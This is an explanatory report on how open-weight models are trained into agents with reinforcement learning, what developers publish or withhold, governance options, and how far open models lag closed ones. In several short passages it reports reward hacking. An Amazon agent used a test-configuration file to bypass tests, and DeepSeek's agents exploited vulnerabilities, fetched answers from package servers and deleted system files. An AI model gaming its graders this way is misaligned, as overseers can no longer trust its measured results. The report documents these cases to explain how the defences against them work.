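# Governing agent-training know-how and the fine-tuning of open AI models

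## How an open model is trained into an agent, and where rules can attach

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, study it and train it further. One kind of further training turns a model that answers questions into an agent, a system that uses tools such as a command line and works through long tasks step by step. The usual method is agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The know-how for doing this is partly in public papers and code, partly inside companies and partly in the experience of people who have done it before. People disagree about whether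 anyone should control its spread, and at what point.

### A training run, from bug report to new weights

The standard example is a software bug. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, describe a task in which the model receives a program at a moment when some of its tests fail. A grader later runs the tests to see whether they pass. Around the task sits the RL environment: the operating system, files and tools with which the model can act. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe how Amazon runs such tasks in production. The order of events is this:

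1. The training program opens a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment holding the faulty program, and gives the model the bug report.
2. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. One complete attempt is a rollout, and its record is a trajectory.
3. When the model stops, the training program extracts the changes as a patch and applies the patch in a second sandbox.
4. Reward code runs the tests there and turns the result into a score. A patch that fails the tests scores zero.
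5. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights, and the updated model goes on to further tasks.

The adjustment works by comparison. Amazon uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, attempt *i* receives an advantage

A_i = r_i − r̄

where r_i is its reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. Suppose the model tries the bug eight times, and two attempts pass and score 1. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The update makes the choices in the passing attempts somewhat likelier and those in the failing attempts somewhat less likely. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks therefore have to suit the model's level. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a pass rate of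 at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that the model passes about 70% of the time may be ready for the bin.

What the model learns this way depends on the reward code, which is easy to get wrong. In an example of what practitioners call reward hacking, one of Amazon's earlier agents used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. The training program now leaves such files out of the patch. Correct patches can also get the wrong score. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference patches under varying conditions, and 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound network access. Amazon now checks before training that each task's reference patch passes and an empty patch fails, and on two tasks the empty patch passed.

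Useful training runs can be small. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes an open software framework for agentic RL, reports that RL alone, on about 6,000 training examples, raised the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from about 32% to a peak of 42% on a multilingual benchmark of the same kind. Companies also build products this way. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial coding agent built from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Software repair suits the method unusually well because tests can grade the work automatically, so the two benchmark gains don't show how much training would help on work that a program cannot easily score.

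### The ingredients

| Ingredient | In the bug-repair example | Can others copy it at no cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model at the start of the run | Yes, once public |
| RL environments and tasks | The faulty program, the bug report, the sandbox and its tools | Yes, once public, but making and running them costs money |
| Reward code | The tests and the program that runs them | Yes, once public |
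| Trajectories | Records of earlier attempts | Yes, once public |
| Algorithm | GRPO or a relative of it | Yes, where a paper or code describes it |
| Infrastructure | Software that starts sandboxes, generates rollouts and distributes new weights | The code, yes; a working installation, no |
| Settings | Learning rate, attempts per task, length limits | Yes, but they may not suit another model |
| Compute | AI chips for the model, ordinary processors for the sandboxes | No |
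| Experienced people | Engineers who can tell a broken grader from a weak model | No |

The gap between the cost of making something and the cost of copying it is widest for environments and tasks. Barber and Denain's sources put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights raise the price four- to fivefold. But a task is a set of files, so once its owner posts them, others can copy them for free.

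Running the files is harder. Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, and bursts of requests could overwhelm shared services even when processors were free. Most of those runs used only 16 Nvidia B200 chips, so keeping the systems working was at least as much of a difficulty as the number of AI chips.

Anyone can copy a setting such as the learning rate from a paper, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory of RL is too undeveloped to predict good settings for a given base model, the model from which RL starts, so the team had to find them by running multiple experiments. A recipe, meaning a published account detailed enough for others to try to repeat, can shorten that search but not remove it. Some of what remains is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have not written down or cannot fully write down. Labor is also a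 constraint. Barber and Denain heard that subject experts to write tasks are fairly easy to find, and that the bottleneck is managing them and checking their work.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Developers who release a model rarely release everything in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lays out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. Most models called "open source" are in between. They are open-weight models, which means the developer publishes the weights but not the training code or data. At another level, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines but lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further) through an online service, so the developer can still see and stop the fine-tuning.

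Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a fully open model. Its release includes the training data for every stage, including reinforcement learning, as well as the code, intermediate versions of the model and the training logs. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, points out that an organisation with only a model's weights can train it further, but would need the upstream materials and recipes to rebuild it with a different data mixture or pretraining objective.

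That limit matters less for agentic RL, which starts from finished weights. A developer can also publish the RL step in full on top of a base model whose training remains secret. *Agent Lightning v1.0* does roughly this with a Qwen model, and its code, scripts and data pipeline are public. Ettinger and colleagues warn that undisclosed pretraining data may already contain the benchmark questions, which would make it hard to tell what the RL contributed. That possibility is a reason for some caution about the 14.6-point gain for Qwen3.5-9B.

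### Counting the computation

Several of the rules under discussion depend on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, regulators like this measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it tracks both cost and capability. The study adds that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers get more of their gains from other techniques.

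The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two standard estimates. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are word fragments. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and four to calculate how to correct the weights. The approximation holds for large dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In the European Commission's example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

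The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieved. For a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Olmo 3's developers published the inputs to both formulas, so the results can be compared. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and went through initial pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That stage used 512 H100s for nine and a half days and 1,024 for another 35. At the 41% utilisation that Ettinger and colleagues report, the second formula gives about 1.4 × 10^24. Much of the difference is downtime, because the day counts include crashes and restarts, while the 41% applies to training at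 normal speed. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%, and on these figures a careless choice of U would produce an error of about that size.

The first formula, six times parameters times training tokens, leaves out the compute that reinforcement learning uses to generate rollouts. The model has to generate each rollout before it can learn from it, and in most of Amazon's runs eight of the 16 chips did only that.

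### What changes when the weights are public

A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit how fast customers send requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off an account or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over downloaded copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Deleting a model from a hosting website deters casual users but does not remove the copies people have already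 saved.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over its later training. A downstream modifier, someone other than the original developer who alters the model, can remove its safeguards or give it abilities that it lacked when the developer tested it. Agentic RL mainly adds abilities, although even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Open models often pass through several modifiers in several countries, and Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to establish who is accountable for harm. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest models take so much compute and skill to run and fine-tune that deliberate misuse at the frontier would come mostly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models need much less of both, as the small Qwen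 runs show.

The same freedom makes open release useful. Some safety research needs direct access to a model's parameters, which online services do not provide. Smaller firms can build on a model they could not afford to train, hospitals can keep patient records on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model themselves. Defenders against cyberattack can run and modify a model without depending on a handful of suppliers. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, discuss these benefits alongside the risks and leave the balance to be judged release by release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts the benefits for weaker models but opposes open weights for frontier models.

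Casper and colleagues extend the argument from weights to know-how, saying that a rigorous science of managing open models needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well. If they are right, restricting training recipes would also hamper the people who study how to make open models safe.

### Where a rule can take hold

Rules can apply before a training run begins, by governing what developers publish. Z.AI withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 until vetted security partners had evaluated the model, and a developer could do the same with environments, reward code or a recipe. This only works before publication, because anyone can copy the material afterwards.

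Export controls apply when someone transfers controlled technology abroad or, under American law, releases it to a foreign national inside the country, which counts as a deemed export. In principle, they can cover know-how that passes from one person to another and never appears in a paper.

Rules can also attach to the training run itself in two ways. First, a law can place duties on the act of modifying a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a modifier who changes a model enough becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The Commission's indicative threshold for this is one third of the original training compute. Second, a law can set a threshold for total training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

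Other rules use a capability-based trigger, so duties begin once tests show that a model can do certain things, however little compute went into it. Somebody has to run those tests, and further training can make the results outdated. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest models whenever post-training methods, tool use or agent capabilities change materially.

Most modifiers rely on other people's services. They accept a licence, download weights from a site such as Hugging Face and often rent their chips. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control once weights are public, though they note that people often upload modified copies without the original model's use restrictions. A modifier who has already saved the weights and owns the chips needs neither the platform nor a company to rent chips from.

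## What open developers publish and what they hold back

Holding back material only makes a difference if developers would otherwise publish it, and for most open models they publish little more than the weights. Developers who train models as agents differ in how much else they publish.

### Seven releases compared

Amazon released Ergo, a model for software and office work, on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) says customers can run the weights on their own hardware or customize them with their own data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the announcement a launch post rather than a technical report. Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

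Moonshot had published more with the previous model. *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the full weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the research notes *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis also found six engineering repositories under permissive licences, including the sandbox platform Moonshot used for agentic RL. Moonshot kept the training datasets private and, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, published only its method of collecting them. DeepSeek made a similar choice about its data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) links to the model's weights and describes at length how the company built its training tasks.

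Other developers publish the training step itself. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on another company's base model, GLM-4.5-Air, and the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* gives the complete recipe for what Prime Intellect added, along with its training software and a public hub for environments. The fully open Olmo 3 also belongs to this group. The longest list of published materials is for K2-Horizon, a family of six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

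In the table, "described" means that the developer explains how it made something but did not publish it. "Pipeline" means that the developer published programs that others can use to generate the material. A dash means that the release documents and reviews mention no public copy, though one may still exist.

| Release | Weights | Algorithm | RL environments | Reward code | Task data | Trajectories | Infrastructure code |
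|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Yes | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Described | Described | — | Described | — | Partly |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | Described | Described | Described | Described | — | Described |
| INTELLECT-3 | Yes | Code | Yes | With the environments | With the environments | — | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Code | — | Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
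| K2-Horizon | Yes | Code | Pipeline | Code | Pipeline | Pipeline | Yes |

Large commercial developers are more willing to discuss algorithms than to release tasks, and according to DeepSeek, the tasks are the valuable part. DeepSeek used standard post-training algorithms for V4.1-Flash and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to larger, more varied and more checkable tasks and environments. DeepSeek is judging its own model, but others also treat tasks as a central difficulty. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists building simulated workplaces, designing tasks and verifying success at scale as the first of four core problems.

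### What a downloader gets from the weights alone

RL changes the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets the trained skill. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 77.9% of DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. This is the highest score among the 13 models compared, which include closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who downloads the model can use that ability without seeing any of Moonshot's training tasks. Withholding the recipe therefore doesn't limit use of the model, but makes it harder to train the model further or to give another model the same skill.

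Training an open model further is harder without the original developer's tasks, but Cursor did it with Composer 2. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Moonshot's release of the underlying model as consisting of post-trained checkpoints. Cursor chose K2.5 after testing candidate models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It then trained the model on a large body of further code and ran RL on tasks resembling real sessions in its editor. During RL, the model's average performance and its best performance across several attempts both improved, so the training seems to have done more than make existing successes more frequent. Cursor still needed tasks of its own, and it could model them on how people used its product.

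Trajectories are probably the easiest withheld item to replace. Anyone with the weights can run the model on new tasks, keep the attempts that succeed and train another model on them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) complain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers rarely disclose in a standard way when one model was trained on another's outputs, so outsiders often cannot tell which models learned from which.

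A developer that publishes a strong coding model but withholds its environments has still released a tool that can help others build replacements. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used the model itself to set up software environments, and it trained V4.1-Flash specifically to write better tasks. DeepSeek says this ability is still far from perfect.

### The cost of rebuilding tasks and graders

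For the largest developers, even the sandboxes are a serious expense. codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's agentic RL ran in 51 million sandboxes. DeepSeek needed millions at once and redesigned its system to fit more than 2,500 on each machine, up from about 1,000.

The tasks take more work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains how the company turns public GitHub projects, and coding sessions from its employees and partners, into training tasks:

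1. An AI agent checks whether the project can run in a sealed container and whether a program can verify the result. It picks a starting point, designs a task and lists what the grader should check.
2. Another agent installs the software, writes the task description and tests, and deletes anything that would reveal the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspecting agent reads their attempts and looks for faults in the environment, checks that do not match the instructions, and ways to cheat.
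5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it, adjusts checks that are too easy or too hard, and sends it back for verification.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained on 24,667 coding tasks, 50,275 search tasks and 5,908 tasks in which the model writes code to solve a reasoning problem, and the company synthesized another 1,827 environments for general agents. Buying the coding tasks alone would cost about $5 million to $49 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted. DeepSeek instead collected millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes from GitHub and had an agent build the environments, so the purchase price is better read as an upper limit on the cost for a developer that can automate the work.

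The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes building tasks both from GitHub bug fixes and by inserting new bugs into working software. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the model builds environments while running inside commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Both teams put considerable effort into checking their tasks. Qwen's developers use an agent to remove ambiguous tasks and tests that do not match their tasks. IQuest's system checks whether the instructions, reference solution, environment and grader agree with one another, and rejects tests that are too weak.

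Reward code also has to hold up when the model being trained tries to cheat, as DeepSeek's agents often did. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, some found answers on the servers that supply software packages, and others deleted system files and crashed their own environments. The company responded by restricting each sandbox's network access and counting a crash as a failed attempt. An imitator who copied a test suite would not get these defences, although a public sandbox platform may supply some of them.

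Public collections replace part of what the companies withhold. *SETA* (2026), on training command-line agents, cites R2E-Gym for software engineering environments, Endless Terminals for command-line tasks, and Harbor for running agents in containers. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) cites others, including OpenThoughts-Agent for data recipes, and EnvScaler and ScaleEnv for generating tool-use environments. For web research, *QUEST* (2026) presents an open recipe built entirely on synthetic tasks, and its 35-billion-parameter model approaches or beats closed research agents across eight benchmarks.

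Records of real work are harder to replace. Cursor compared its internal test, drawn from its engineers' coding sessions, with two public benchmarks. The median task changed 181 lines of code in the internal test and 7 to 10 in the public ones, and its description was 390 characters long rather than 1,185 or more. Cursor has a commercial reason to stress the difference, and these are test tasks rather than training tasks. But public training tasks often come from GitHub bug fixes, as the public benchmarks do, so they are probably also biased toward small, well-described jobs. To collect records of real work, DeepSeek asks employees and partners to use its latest model in their daily work. It then builds imitations of the business software they used and recreates the situations in which the model failed. An outsider could copy this procedure, but would need a comparable group of users.

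### Reasons for holding material back

Developers readily explain why they publish. Moonshot says it released K3's weights to help research and speed adoption, and Amazon says its customers wanted control over their AI. Developers' reasons for withholding material are harder to document and must largely be inferred from how they make it and what it is worth.

Developers most likely keep environments private to protect a commercial advantage. Barber and Denain found that buyers pay extra for exclusive rights to a task. Publishing the task would destroy that premium. If DeepSeek is right about the source of its gains, publishing its tasks would also give competitors the main thing that distinguishes its post-training. Moonshot did give away infrastructure, its sandbox platform, presumably because it expected to lose less by doing so or to gain something from outside users.

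Copyright and confidentiality give developers another reason to hold back training material. A task made from a software project contains that project's code, and a replica of a commercial website imitates somebody's product. Chae and colleagues point out that a permissive licence on the weights does not remove the claims of people who hold rights in the training data. Because DeepSeek used employees' and partners' sessions, publishing its tasks would also raise a question of consent. K2-Horizon's developers published their pretraining datasets under permissive licences, but for the later stages of training they offer programs that regenerate the data. Whatever their motive, this lets others repeat the work without receiving every file from them.

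Some test tasks have to stay private to be useful. Amazon tests Ergo on tasks from its own businesses and keeps those tasks out of training. Cursor mentions that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. This is a good reason to hide test tasks, though a developer could still publish the tasks it trains on.

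Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example of safety affecting what a developer releases. The security company Irregular had found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the earlier K3 was strong on bounded hacking tasks and particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the new weights. According to Maier, Moonshot says it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it.

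Moonshot kept dangerous material out of the model and, as far as its account goes, did not train on such material and then withhold the tasks. Other safety precautions have also concerned the weights. Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could through fine-tuning before releasing it. No case has turned up of an open developer withholding RL environments, reward code or a training recipe on stated safety grounds. That is only moderate evidence that none has done so, since a company with a private collection of hacking tasks might prefer not to mention it.

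### Withholding only the dangerous tasks

A developer could release its algorithms, sandbox software, and ordinary coding and office tasks, but hold back the tasks, graders and trajectories for fields such as cyberattack or biological weapons. Researchers and small companies would still get most of the benefit, because most of them want agents for ordinary work.

The protection gained by withholding training tasks depends on what the weights can already do. Anyone with a copy of K3 has its hacking ability, so hiding the tasks that produced it would achieve little. Withholding them matters more for K3.1 Pro, because someone who wanted to restore the missing skill would have to train the model again, and a ready-made set of hacking tasks with working graders would make that easier. Withholding tasks is therefore most useful when the developer also removes the skill from the weights, as Moonshot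 tried to do.

The proposal also assumes that a developer can separate dangerous skills from useful ones. Moonshot's case is mildly encouraging because K3.1 Pro did so well on DeepSWE after the company cut its hacking data. But the benchmark does not measure how far the model's hacking ability fell or how much of it fine-tuning would restore. Finding a flaw in a program is also part of repairing it, so a developer would have to decide what to do with many tasks that help both attackers and defenders.

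A public pipeline that turns software projects into tasks can also undermine withholding, because it works regardless of the tasks' purpose. Someone can feed it different material and produce some of what the developer withheld. This is easiest where a program can grade the result, as it often can in computing. Where grading takes laboratory work or rare expertise, the withheld reward code and expert judgements would be much harder to replace. Selective withholding should therefore delay others for longer in biology than in hacking, although this is an inference from how graders work and nobody has measured it.

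Withholding hacking tasks would also hurt defenders, because security teams can use these tasks to train models that find flaws before attackers do. A developer could share the tasks with vetted partners, as Z.AI did with its weights, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and someone has to decide who qualifies.

### When another developer publishes

Even a well-chosen line may fail if other developers draw it elsewhere. Suppose that *n* developers have equivalent sets of dangerous tasks, and that each keeps its set private with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that no set becomes public is

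P(all private) = p^n

If each of eight developers independently withholds with probability *p* = 0.9, the chance that all of them withhold is about 0.43, so publication is more likely than not even though each developer is very likely to show restraint. Only the developer that withholds loses reputation and outside help, and the benefit of withholding disappears as soon as someone else publishes. Each developer therefore has a reason to question whether it should hold back at all. A company's own earlier release can also undo the benefit of withholding. K3 remains on the computers of everyone who downloaded it, whatever Moonshot later removed from K3.1 Pro.

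The result depends heavily on the number of developers. With two instead of eight, the probability that everything stays private rises to 0.81. The number is plainly large for ordinary coding tasks, since many groups publish tasks or ways of making them, but it may be much smaller in fields where writing and grading tasks takes rare expertise. Another developer's release also replaces withheld material only where it covers the same ground, and a collection of simple exercises is a poor substitute for a realistic environment that took specialists months to build.

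A temporary advantage can also be worth having. If a rival publishes equivalent tasks six months later, defenders have had six months to repair software or prepare in other ways, though the delay helps only if they use it.

Developers' decisions are also correlated. A shared norm, or a common condition from funders or customers, could make all of them more likely to hold back, but a prominent release by one could make the others feel that restraint has become pointless. Developers might agree more easily on withholding environments than weights, because most large developers already keep their environments private for commercial reasons and would give up little by promising to withhold the dangerous ones. But commercial secrecy is an unreliable safeguard, because a company's reasons for keeping a task private may have nothing to do with how dangerous the task is.

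The burden would fall mainly on universities and on developers whose purpose is to let others reproduce their work, such as the teams behind Olmo 3, K2-Horizon and INTELLECT-3. Some of these have funders who could ask for restraint. The US National Science Foundation, Amazon and Cisco, for example, supported QUEST. A funding condition limited to dangerous tasks would barely affect a project like QUEST, whose tasks are to find facts and write reports with citations. Funding conditions would not restrain a developer that funds its own work and sees an advantage in publishing.

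## Whether secrecy at the leading laboratories slows others

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret, along with most of what they know about training them. If that secrecy works, other developers should take longer to reach the same abilities, so researchers usually look for an effect by measuring the delay.

### What the laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI used to explain its RL in some detail. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, named the algorithm and gave the number of training prompts and of contractors who wrote and ranked answers. A year later, its GPT-4 technical report left out the training method, the data and the amount of compute, citing competition and safety. When the company announced o1, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024, it said that large-scale RL had taught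 the model to work through problems in a long chain of thought, and that results kept improving with more RL and more time to think. It did not disclose the algorithm, the tasks or the reward code. The system cards that closed laboratories publish with new models usually cover tests of the finished model at length but describe its RL in a few general sentences.

The laboratories also withhold raw reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary from the start, and named competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but switched to summaries with Claude 4 three months later. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) quotes security researchers who say that leading providers normally hide the traces to protect intellectual property and limit leaks.

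A competitor wants these traces because it can train its own model on them. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, even after some further RL. So providing only summaries does withhold something useful for training, at least in that field and by OpenAI's own measurement.

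Some techniques never reach the public. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* describes a method that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model and makes it reveal less of its thinking.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case of others catching up with a secret RL method took place over about nine months:

- **September 12, 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview.
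- **November 20, 2024:** DeepSeek lets the public try an early reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview.
- **December 19, 2024:** Google releases an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.
- **January 20, 2025:** DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and a paper on its training.
- **February 24, 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model.
- **May 28, 2025:** DeepSeek releases an improved R1.

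DeepSeek's paper disclosed much of what OpenAI had withheld. Its rewards for mathematics and programming followed simple rules, which mainly checked whether the final answer was right and whether the output had the required format. The training algorithm was GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. The paper also listed approaches that had failed, which saves imitators time. DeepSeek's method produced results similar to OpenAI's, but outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI had used the same method.

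R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview, and tests differ on whether it had caught up by then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on a composite of reasoning benchmarks. By its figures, the improved R1 closed that gap in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

Neither figure is the time it took to work out the method, because companies don't release a model on the day they learn how to train it. If OpenAI had a working method *a* days before releasing o1-preview, and DeepSeek had one *b* days before releasing R1, then DeepSeek was behind in know-how by

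130 + a − b days.

With *a* = 200 and *b* = 60, for example, the lag would be 270 days. Both numbers are unknown, but *a* may well have been large, since according to Cloutier and colleagues GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, Anthropic needed little help beyond the announcement.

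### How far behind open models are now

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. The calculation uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines benchmark results on a scale meant to stay comparable over time. It takes an open model's score, finds the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as high, and counts the days since:

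lag on day t = t − (first day a closed model reached the open model's score)

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best closed model scored 368 on that date. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323 and was 177 days behind.

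Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). The estimate uses a cybersecurity version of the group's general capabilities index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting from those months to October gives the lag of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

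Raschka's figure of three months and Epoch's of six to seven therefore differ in what they measure, which open model they rate and how long that model had been out. Other groups have measured the gap in other ways. They include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Mozilla in *The state of open source AI* (2026).

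| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish, from data by the evaluator METR | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
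| Barry and Lee, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | About 8 months |

AISI's result is the most informative about agents because it tested short and long tasks separately. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched only a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used few networks.

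It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed in its tests. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have caught up about twice as fast in each successive period, taking 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. However, open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, a much smaller improvement on the 8.5 months they took to pass o1. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months in October 2025, according to a list of its estimates, to four in May 2026. Benchmarks probably also overstate how good open models are. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can build RL environments that closely resemble public tests. They themselves still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 beats it on their composite.

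### What causes the delay

A gap of a few months would be consistent with secrecy working for that long, but also with open developers having no secrets left to discover and fewer chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI) combined. Most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments, so a developer with less compute learns more slowly even if nobody is hiding anything.

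The o1 episode is some evidence that compute is not the whole explanation. Google has far more compute than DeepSeek but released a reasoning model only a month before DeepSeek did. Anthropic also had more and released one a month after DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for o1, so in this case a tenfold difference did not stop DeepSeek from building a reasoning model. The comparison of release dates is rough, because companies choose them for many reasons.

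A developer that learned the secret on the day of release would still need time to use it. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes three months. On that assumption, publishing o1's recipe could have saved DeepSeek at most about 40 of the 130 days. The saving could have been larger, because reinforcement learning starts from a finished model and DeepSeek's run may have been much shorter than three months.

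The same reasoning applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro. If its training took about three months, Moonshot was already well into it when Fable 5.1 came out, 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights were released, so it can't have copied much from that model. Moonshot seems to be improving in parallel with Anthropic, some distance behind, more than waiting to copy its latest release.

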